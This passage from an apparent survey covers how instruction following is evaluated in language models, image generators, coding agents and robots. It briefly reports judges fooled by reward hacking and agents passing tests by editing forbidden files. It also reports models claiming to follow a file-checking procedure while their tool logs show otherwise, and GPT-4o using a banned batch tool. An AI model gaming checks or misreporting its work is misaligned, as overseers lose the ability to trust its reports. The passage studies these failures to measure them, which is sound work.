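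The margin falls to about 1.4 points, a margin that would otherwise take around 870 random labels. All these margins assume that the judge has graded many thousands of constraints and that constraints fail independently. In practice they would be wider, because constraints often fail together in the same answer.

Estimates of the judge's error rates, $a$ and $b$, can be reused across models only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Compared with the other judges in ComplexIF, GPT-OSS 120B tended to score weak models higher and strong models lower, which suggests that error rates can depend on the model being graded. It is therefore safer to label a small sample from each model than a large sample from one.

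Human labels can also improve the judge. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on expert verdicts with written justifications, and its F1 against human labels rose from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as o3-mini's. The untrained judge was easier to fool with reward hacking, such as answers that claimed to meet all requirements. A better judge needs less correction, but one with an F1 of 0.73 still makes many errors.

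### When the labellers disagree

These corrections treat the human label as the truth. Some disagreements between labellers are mistakes that a recount can settle, as when one counts 49 words and the other counts 51. But if one finds a letter polite and the other finds it curt, the label they agree on after discussion may only reflect which of them gave way.

After Wen and colleagues had labelled the constraints, they asked two people to review each pair of answers where one seemed better, and kept only the 71% of pairs that both approved. Dropping the disputed pairs gives a cleaner test of whether a judge can rank answers, but it probably also makes the test easier than ordinary use, where a judge can't skip them.

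A majority vote, which Qin and colleagues used, keeps every case but doesn't record how close the vote was. Suppose three people read 100 letters, and two of the three find each letter polite. The majority vote labels 100% of the letters polite, although a randomly chosen labeller would, on average, disagree about a third of them. Recording each letter as 0.67 instead of 1 preserves the split, and the correction based on accepted and rejected constraints still works because it uses only averages.

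For questions of taste, it may be better to ask the person who made the request. In AdvancedIF, the person who writes each request already writes its rubric, so having them grade the answers as well would be a small step. That wouldn't help with facts they don't know.

If labellers keep disagreeing about a question, researchers can split it further. "Is it polite?" could become "Does it greet the landlord?" and "Does it avoid insults?" Labellers would agree more often on these questions, but a letter can pass both and still be sarcastic.

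## Whether a generated image matches its prompt

To check a picture against "two red cups left of a blue plate", a program first has to recognise what the picture shows.

### From similarity to questions

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the simplest measure. CLIP turns the picture into a vector $v$ and the text into a vector $c$, and

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

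The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale to about 0 to 1. The measure was designed for captions of photographs, and it detects wrong objects well. When one caption was correct and the other had a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct one scored higher 87% of the time.

CLIPScore is much worse at word order. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give matching pairs a high similarity and mismatched pairs a low one. Most mismatched captions describe something else entirely, so CLIP could usually recognise them from the words alone and probably learned little about word order. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the example of "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse",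 which CLIP tends to confuse. They also report results on Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIPScore got all the matches right in 7.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

CLIP also counts poorly, and its score comes with no explanation. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the single similarity score with questions about the image. GPT-3 splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions about each, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model filters out bad questions, and a visual question-answering model answers the rest from the image. The score is the share of answers that agree with the prompt. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

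Some of TIFA's questions overlap, which gives part of the prompt extra weight. Others cover two facts at once, so a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) splits the prompt into single facts and records which facts depend on others. If there is no motorcycle, the method skips the question about its colour. Without this rule, a question-answering model may output both that there is no motorcycle and that it is blue.

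Lin, Pathak and colleagues propose VQAScore, which returns to a single question: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". This avoids badly written questions, but a low score again doesn't show what is wrong.

It is unclear how much question-based measures improve on CLIPScore. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon et al. (2024) tested whether these measures rank images with more errors below images with fewer. TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, which are both question-based, did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of natural errors made by image models.

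### GenEval and its object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used an object detector instead. The detector was trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object. It outlines each object it finds and gives a confidence score. GenEval normally accepts objects that score above 0.3, but raises the threshold to 0.9 for counting because the detector otherwise reports too many. To check "left of", a program compares the centres of the two objects. To check colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to select from a list of colours. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

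The table scores four imaginary pictures against the prompt "two red cups left of a blue plate". The CLIPScore and VQAScore values are invented but typical of these measures. The six questions ask whether there are cups, whether there are two, whether they are red, whether there is a plate, whether it is blue, and whether the cups are to its left.

| | All correct | Colours swapped | Three cups | No plate |
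|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Six questions | 6/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| VQAScore | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| GenEval's rules | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The score of 3/6 counts skipped questions as failures. If the program dropped them from the average, the picture without a plate would score 3/4, more than the one with swapped colours. The last row is not strictly accurate, because "plate" is not one of COCO's 80 object types. GenEval could score this prompt only if "plate" were changed to "bowl".

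In 2023, GenEval's verdicts agreed with human annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore, with the best pass mark for each task, agreed with annotators on 80%. The difference between GenEval and CLIPScore was larger for counting, at 22 points.

### GenEval against people, two years later

GenEval became a standard test for new image models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval's results still matched human judgements. They generated a picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with each of eight models released since 2022. For the six newer models, they also generated pictures from prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions. Three people judged each picture against the original short prompt, for a total of 23,226 judgements. The raters answered separately whether the picture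 matched the prompt and whether it was well drawn, so that a badly drawn dog would still count as a dog.

The table gives the percentage of pictures judged correct.

| | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
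| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Claimed improvements over the previous best model are often 2 or 3 points, so an error of this size can easily reverse a ranking. With rewritten prompts, people ranked Gemini first of the six models, while GenEval ranked it fourth.

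GenEval was also nearly saturated, but its scores didn't show this. With rewritten prompts, Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini all satisfied people at least 94.8% of the time, while their GenEval scores were only 80 to 87.

### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues blame the detector. In COCO's photographs, a dining table is usually seen from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table that looked different, the detector called it a bench and GenEval failed the picture. Bagel also correctly placed a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector mistook the toothbrush for a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds. The prompts and the detector are the same as in 2023, but the generated pictures now look less like the photographs the detector learned from. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark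 drift.

These examples are convincing, but the growing gap doesn't by itself show that the detector got worse. Suppose GenEval always accepts 80% of correct pictures and 19% of wrong ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 42.5% of its pictures correct, the expected score is

$$0.425 \times 0.80 + 0.575 \times 0.19 \approx 0.45,$$

which is what GenEval reported. For Gemini, with 93.1% correct, the same error rates give 0.76, again almost exactly the reported score. The two kinds of error cancelled out for the old models, but a model that is nearly always right leaves almost nothing to accept wrongly. GenEval already disagreed with people about 17% of individual pictures in 2023, and the averages hid it.

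Fixed error rates don't explain everything, though. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini almost the same score, but GenEval's error was 11.0 points for Qwen-Image and 17.7 for Gemini. Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 medium also had similar human scores, but errors of 10.1 and 5.4 points. The pictures themselves must also matter, as Kamath and colleagues argue, although the model's age alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen-Image is newer than Flux. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing, for each model, how often GenEval rejects pictures that people accept.

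Some errors come from the rules rather than the detector. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the outlines of the two objects overlap heavily, so the position rule is likely to fail the picture. The annotators had a looser rule for "above", which they could apply to either the flat picture or the three-dimensional scene it shows.

Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval so that researchers could replace its parts as better ones appeared. A new detector would fix many of these errors, but the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones unless someone rescored the old models too.

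### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The prompts come from templates, so a program can write a question for every atom.

Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability $P(a_i)$ that the question-answering model Qwen3-VL assigns to the right answer for each of the $n$ atoms. The ordinary average of these estimates the share of constraints satisfied. For the all-satisfied rate, they use the geometric mean,

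$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

In one example, Flux generated the wrong number of bicycles and cows but got everything else right. The two counts had probabilities near zero and the other five atoms each had a probability of 0.99, so the ordinary average was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

People also ticked off the atoms for a subset of the prompts. The table gives results without rewriting.

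| | Atoms correct (people) | Whole picture correct (people) | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 22.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 16.0% | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 44.6 |

Qwen-Image had the best result with rewriting, at 35.8%. Gemini got the objects right 99% of the time but the counts only about 70% of the time. It satisfied the whole prompt in 58% of cases when the prompt had three atoms and in 4% when it had ten.

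Kamath and colleagues compared scoring methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well on it and still give scores that are too high or too low. Soft-TIFA's score of 44.6 for Gemini is 13.6 points above the human figure, an error not much smaller than GenEval's 17.7 points in the other direction.

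The geometric mean is probably the main reason. Suppose a picture for the cups prompt has three cups, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.02, and the other five atoms get 0.99. The picture is wrong but scores 0.52. With ten atoms and the same mistake, it would score 0.67. Soft-TIFA is therefore suited to ranking models, and it ranks these eight almost as people do, but a score of 45 doesn't mean that 45% of the pictures are right.

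Soft-TIFA may also drift, though more slowly. When Kamath and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a question-answering model from 2024, instead of Qwen3-VL from 2025, VQAScore's AUROC fell from 92.4% to 87.0%, while Soft-TIFA's fell only from 94.5% to 93.0%. VQAScore did worst on image models released after the question-answering model it used. Soft-TIFA's narrow questions seem easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures. But Soft-TIFA scores verbs such as "chasing" and "playing with" much lower than people do, giving recent models an average of 31.4 where people gave them 65.0.

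### Image models in 2026

Some researchers have stopped relying on the original GenEval. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports GenEval scores only for continuity, because they differ from human preferences, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) makes the same criticism. This difference is weaker evidence than Kamath and colleagues' study, since people may prefer a picture for its beauty. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check 227 of its own system's pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them (84%) correct. That result is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' human study, but the check was done by another model and did not cover pictures that GenEval had accepted.

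Other papers still use GenEval, including *RAISE* (2026), which presents a method that repeatedly revises a picture with the help of automatic checks. It reports a GenEval score of 0.94 and states that the test correlates strongly with human judgement. Such a high score is hard to interpret when GenEval rejects so many correct pictures from other models. Revising pictures until they pass automatic checks may favour those that are easy for a detector to read.

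Chance also affects a model's score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, a GenEval 2 score has a standard error of 1.3 points for one image model and 2.4 for another. A 2-point gain measured this way could easily be luck. Generating four pictures per prompt reduces the standard errors to 0.6 and 1.2.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen to be very hard, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. A vision-language model first answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and a single "no" gives the picture a score of zero. For most of the hard questions, the system draws boxes or lines on the picture, for example along the compass needle, then uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to check that they are in the right place and tries again if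 they aren't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes or checks whether the line meets the sun.

| | All hard questions passed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 15.3 |

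Human raters accepted the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, on 96.7% of GenEval's rewritten prompts, but the model scores only 5.5% here. GPT-6 Astra writes a web page that draws the scene, which makes exact numbers easier, though the results look less pleasing. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's score on those that require a calculation from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the answer and the image model only had to draw it. Its score on spatial prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5 after rewriting.

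The judge agreed with people on 94.7% of the easy questions, and taking the majority of three answers raised this only to 95.3%. This agreement is high, but one wrong "no" is enough to fail a good picture.

A bigger concern is that the system leaves a task out of the model's score when it can't place its boxes and lines on the picture. This can happen because the objects are tiny, but also because the text is illegible or the model drew the wrong objects. Some of the worst pictures may therefore not count against the model that made them, and each model's score covers a somewhat different set of tasks. A second score that counts all such tasks as failures would show how much this matters.

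Editing instructions also need questions about what should stay the same. If a user has a picture of two red cups and a blue plate and asks to "make the plate green", a question written from that instruction covers only the plate, so a new picture with a green plate and one cup would pass. The evaluator has to compare the new picture with the old one to catch the missing cup.

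## Instructions to software agents and robots

An evaluator can judge a picture by looking at it. An agent produces a series of actions, and the final result may reveal little about them. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, to leave the settings file alone, and to run all the other tests before saving each change. The agent can make the failing test pass by editing the settings file, and never run the others. The task has succeeded, but the agent has disobeyed two instructions. (Whether the project's maintainers would accept such a fix is a separate matter.)

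An outcome instruction, such as "Fix the failing test", describes a result, while a process instruction, such as "Run all the other tests before saving each change", describes how to reach it. Evaluators can often check an outcome from the final files, but to check a process they need a record of what the agent did.

Rules for agents also come from several places. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six: the agent platform's built-in instructions, the developer's system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's request. Different people write these texts, often without seeing the other texts.

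### What the agent would have done anyway

Harness-IF has a library of 642 rules, based largely on a survey of instruction files in public software projects. Its 60 coding tasks use 302 of these rules, and 256 of those received a verdict. Each task contains 25 to 35 rules, but the agent gets a chance to follow or break only 10 to 27 of them. Huang and colleagues ran 12 models on every task three times, which gave 37,616 pass/fail verdicts. The share of constraints satisfied ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

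The agents satisfied 76.0% of commands to do or avoid something, 79.4% of numeric limits, 79.7% of conditional rules and 90.6% of preferences. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rate was highest for preferences because they often match what the agent would do anyway.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent acts on a rule with probability $c$. Otherwise it behaves as if the rule were absent, and then satisfies it by coincidence with probability $d$. The share of rules it satisfies is

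$$c + (1-c)\,d.$$

An agent that acts on half of its rules ($c$ = 0.5) scores 95% if its default behaviour satisfies them 90% of the time ($d$ = 0.9), but 55% if its default behaviour satisfies them 10% of the time ($d$ = 0.1). The score is close to $c$ only when $d$ is close to zero, so a test of obedience needs rules that the agent's default behaviour would usually break.

Researchers can estimate $d$ by running the same task without the rule. Huang and colleagues did this with nine models and labelled a rule when at least five behaved the same way, which gave labels for 287 rules. Most of the other labels come from earlier human or model-assisted annotation, and the origin of a few is unknown. Only 44% of the verdicts on against-default rules are based on observed behaviour.

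All 12 models did worse on the against-default rules than on the whole set, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (5.8 on average). The whole set includes the against-default rules, which account for 52% of the verdicts, so the average gap between those rules and the rest is larger, at about 5.8/0.48, or 12 points (roughly 72% against 84%).

That makes the explanation for preferences plausible, but Huang and colleagues do not report how well agents followed preferences that oppose the default. The category also includes permissions, which seem hard to break. Preferences account for only 5% of the verdicts, so a few easy rules could raise the figure a lot. A direct test would be to word the same rule as a command and as a preference. If agents normally indent code with spaces, researchers could tell some of them "use tabs" and others "I'd prefer tabs".

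Some failures look like cases where an agent followed a habit instead of the rule. For example, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule explicitly prohibited it. Omissions made up 77% of failures, mostly because more rules require an action than forbid one. Agents broke 24% of the rules that required something and 21% of those that set a ban or an upper limit.

The small differences between types of rule deserve little weight because a model judge, GPT-5.2, took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a second judge often disagreed with it. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two agreed on only 62% of 116 clear verdicts (kappa 0.16). There is stronger evidence for the effect of the default, which also appears in the verdicts that programs reached alone. In those verdicts, the gap between the whole set and the against-default rules averages 13 points.

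Defaults can also distort comparisons between sources of rules. Agents satisfied 83% of the rules in tool descriptions, 74% of those in system prompts and only 55% of those in user requests. The lower rate for user requests does not necessarily mean that agents neglect their users, because user requests were the only source in which every scored rule went against the default.

### When the developer and the user disagree

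Researchers can test whose instructions an agent follows by giving it two contradictory rules. Huang and colleagues did this in a separate pilot with nine mostly older models and four pairs of contradictory style rules. They put the two rules in different places, such as the system prompt and the user's request, and then swapped them so that an agent's tendency to follow one rule over the other would not favour either place. Programs scored all 916 runs, and one rule clearly prevailed in 889 of them.

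The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for chat models, to the results. The strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for the user's request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. The user's rule should therefore beat the developer's rule in the system prompt with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.60-0.57)}} \approx 51\%,$$

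and a rule in a skill description with probability 87%.

An even split between user and developer is a bit surprising, because developers have trained some models to rank the system prompt above the user's request. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) names this "instruction hierarchy" as one reason models neglect the procedures users ask for. But whose instruction the model should follow depends on the rule. A developer who sets a writing style probably wants users to be able to change it, while one who forbids the agent to reveal passwords does not. All four conflicts in the pilot were about style, so they provide no evidence about security rules.

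Conflicts between rules also affect scoring. If evaluators count two contradictory rules as constraints, an agent can satisfy at most one of them. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. To do that, they must judge whose intention matters, which they can't determine from a log of the agent's actions.

Some instructions state the priority explicitly. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 instructions for 50 agent applications, including the coding tool Cursor. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and about a quarter contain rules about other rules. Such a rule may add detail to a constraint, rank several constraints or tell the model to follow only a particular one. Models generally did worst with the last kind, perhaps because the constraints they should have ignored were still in the text.

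GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of the constraints in AgentIF, compared with 87.0% in IFEval. It satisfied every constraint in 26.4% of AgentIF's instructions. The open model QwQ-32B had the highest rate on this stricter measure, at 27.2%. For instructions of more than 6,000 words, the rate was close to zero for every model.

The hardest rules were conditional ones, of which GPT-4o satisfied 35.1%, and rules about tools, of which it satisfied 43.2%. To find out why models break conditional rules, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had broken and removed the condition, so that "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword" became "include the keyword". In more than 30% of cases the model then complied, so it had probably failed to detect that the condition applied. Models usually broke the rules about tools by using a forbidden tool or skipping a required one.

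These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The 72% to 86% in Harness-IF suggests that newer models do better, but the two benchmarks use different rules and judges. AgentIF grades a written response, while Harness-IF also uses the files and logs from a whole run. The results also differ on which instructions are harder to follow, since agents in Harness-IF followed conditional rules slightly more often than plain commands.

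### Promises in the text, actions in the log

An auditor may want an agent to open every file separately so that it doesn't miss an irregularity. The agent's final report cannot show whether it did, because an agent that ran one quick check on all the files could write the same report. Shin therefore compared what models wrote with the log of their tool calls.

In the main experiment, the model had to check 50 files, some with planted errors. It had a tool that reads one file and another that processes a whole batch. Shin ran six models ten times with each of four wordings: "check these files", a version that bans batch reading, one that addresses the model as a senior auditor, and one that mentions a deadline. The table gives the average percentage of files that each model read individually, according to the log.

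| | "Check these files" | Deadline | Senior auditor | Batch reading banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 70 | 60 | 93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model claims in its text to follow the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did. With the plain wording, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. A gap of zero is not always good, because a model that never promises to follow the procedure and never follows it also has a gap of zero.

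The column of zeros is the paper's main result, but it is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's promises suggest that the prompt included an instruction to read the files individually, yet Shin describes this prompt's wording only as "check these files". If the prompt was no more explicit than that, the models read in batches by default and did not disobey any instruction. Explicitly banning batch reading raised individual reading to 90% or more in four of the six models, so most of them could follow the procedure when the instruction was clear.

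The last column gives better evidence of disobedience. GPT-4o read no files individually even when the user had banned batch reading, so it presumably completed the task with the forbidden tool. Oddly, mentioning a deadline worked better on average than the ban (75% against 66%), even though a deadline is a reason to hurry. The prompts may have differed in other ways.

Compliance depended heavily on the procedure. In other experiments, when told to, the same six models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but scanned for personal data and masked it before the analysis only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so the temptation to use one cannot explain the 4%. Shin attributes the gap to training on human preferences, which rewards the text of an answer. Raters can see a written reason, but not whether the model masked the data first.

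That is plausible, but the Harness-IF results suggest a simpler explanation, that models by default give reasons but don't mask data. The two explanations are compatible because training shapes the defaults. Running the tasks without the instruction would at least show how much of the 97% is due to the instruction.

Shin also removed the batch tool in a test with three models. Individual reading rose from 0% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini and to 24% for Llama. Without a batch tool, reading the files one by one is the obvious way to do the job, so this is evidence that the two models can carry out the procedure, but not that they do so because of the instruction. Testing a reminder was more informative. After one correction during the session, the models complied in all 30 sessions with the plain wording.

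### How much the text can reveal

Nine people read the text from 29 of these sessions, without the logs, and judged whether the model had followed the procedure, followed it partly or only claimed to. They hardly agreed (kappa = 0.13). The model had complied in 15 of the sessions, but the majority recognised none of them. Model judges given the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best was right 60% of the time.

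Shin argues that no future judge could close this gap, using a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the text, $B$ the actions and $f(Y)$ the verdict of a judge who sees only the text. Then

$$I(B; f(Y)) \le I(B; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. However clever the judge, the verdict cannot contain more information about the actions than the text does.

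This is correct, but the text may still contain a lot of information. For example, an agent might write "I checked all 50 files in one batch". Shin's conclusion that the text is useless for detecting the gap depends almost entirely on assuming that whatever the text fails to predict on average about the actions is completely independent of the text.

The experiments don't fit the strong version of the claim very well either. The best model judge's 60% is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three categories, although 29 sessions is a small sample. The human raters did worse than guessing, which would have got about 5 of the 15 right. They seem to have been too suspicious or to have read the wrong cues, so part of the problem may be the raters rather than the text.

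The weaker claim is enough for practical purposes. Two runs can end with the same text after different actions, and only a record of the actions shows the difference. Logs are also easy to check, because a program can count the files that an agent opened. But a log doesn't show whether the agent used the contents of those files. The planted errors help, because an agent that reports them has at least processed the files somehow.

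None of the six models is current in late 2026, and the exact percentages have probably changed. The method would work just as well for newer models.

### Robots that carry out the wrong task

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time, which looks like almost perfect command conformity.

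*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, different lighting and reworded instructions. In one rewording, the plate that the robot should push became "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change did. It lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, from 97.1% to 81.5%.

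A robot can cope with new wording because it interprets it correctly or because it ignores it. To distinguish the two, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction and found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that differ in which object to move. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test and reports success rates for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

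| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5, without | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

In the "goal" group, every task starts from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task, and both models fail without it. In the other groups, the arrangement of objects often gives the task away. On the "object" tasks, the instruction adds just 0.2 points to OpenVLA-OFT's score, so a success rate of 98.4% is almost no evidence that the robot follows commands. (Fei and colleagues found a clear drop for this model only on the "long" tasks, so the two studies disagree about the details.)

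A robot that guesses the task when it has no instruction might still obey an instruction that contradicts its guess, so both studies also changed the instruction. Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both cans in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to pick up the soup.

Fang and colleagues built a larger test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in scenes from LIBERO. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, whether the robot completed the instructed task, and whether it completed the training task instead.

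| | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Scoring the old task separately helps distinguish robots that find the new task too hard from those that do the old task instead. π0.5 completed the old task 61% of the time although nobody had asked for it, which the difficulty of the new tasks would not explain. In one group of tasks, the researchers also removed the object from the old task, and average success on the instructed task rose from 20% to 40%. The robots were able to do some of these tasks, but the familiar object had diverted them.

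Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong as a general statement. Rewording the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA model's score by 50 points, which would not have happened if the text had no effect. The results for the "goal" tasks also show that models use the instruction when nothing else identifies the task.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found the same pattern in a more controlled test. They swapped the instruction in two kinds of scene. Where only the instruction had identified the task in training, a model completed the newly instructed task in 97% of trials. Where the layout had also identified it, a model of the same design did so in 0%. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% on the first and 0% on the second, so it could follow instructions but had learned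 to do so only where the layout did not identify the task. π0.5 was less extreme. In scenes where the layout identifies the task, it obeyed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time.

The training data probably explain much of this. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If a kitchen scene always comes with the same command, a model can ignore the command without performing worse in training.

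Fang and colleagues also use the comparison between runs with and without an instruction to improve the robot's behaviour. At each step, they calculate the movement $a_1$ that the model would make with the instruction and the movement $a_0$ that it, or a separate model trained without language, would make without one. The robot then performs

$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_1 - a_0),$$

where a value of $\omega$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the instruction. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the right without the instruction, towards the soup, and 6 cm to the right with it. With $\omega$ = 3, it moves 10 + 3 × (6 − 10) = −2, or 2 cm to the left, towards the sauce. With the separate model, this raised π0.5's success on the instructed tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot still did the wrong task more often than the right one.

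Scores for newer robot models come mostly from rewording tests. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenPI had the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, at 85.3%, but came fourth on LIBERO-Para, a test of paraphrased instructions. UnifoLM-VLA-0 came first on LIBERO-Para and third on LIBERO-Plus. The language part of LIBERO-Plus also gives different results from LIBERO-Para, so a claim that a robot is "robust to language" depends on which rewordings the test uses.

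Neither test can replace one that changes what the robot is asked to do. The correct action stays the same when only the wording changes, so a robot that ignores language could do well on both tests and still pick up the soup when asked for the tomato sauce.

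## Tests that know the user's intention in advance

If a user asks a robot for the tomato sauce and it picks up the soup, the mistake is clear. Most requests are less clear. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to make a cover letter "a bit more formal", and the new version is more formal but also 60 words longer. A judge who sees only the request and the letter has to guess how much "a bit" is and whether the writer minds the extra length, and a smarter judge would only guess more accurately.

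Researchers can avoid guessing what the user intended by giving the user a goal before the test starts, having the person who has the goal judge the result, or letting the model find out more as it works.

### Reproducing a picture

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) fixed the goal by showing people a picture and asking them to reproduce it. The researchers used each of ten image models to generate goal pictures from random captions. A participant then had five attempts to prompt the same model for a copy, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. Other people compared the copies with the goal.

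The goal picture comes from the model itself because a disappointing result can have two causes. The model may be unable to draw what the user wants, or it may be able to draw it but the user can't find the prompt that makes it do so. Let $r^*$ be the user's rating of the best conceivable picture, $r_m$ the rating of the best picture the model can produce, and $r$ the rating of the picture the user ends up with. Then

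$$r^* - r = \underbrace{(r^* - r_m)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_m - r)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

If a user would give the best conceivable logo 10 points, the best logo the model can produce 9, and the logo they actually get 5, then one point of the loss comes from the model's drawing ability and four from the difficulty of steering it. When the goal is a picture the model itself generated, the model is able to produce it, so any loss comes from the difficulty of steering.

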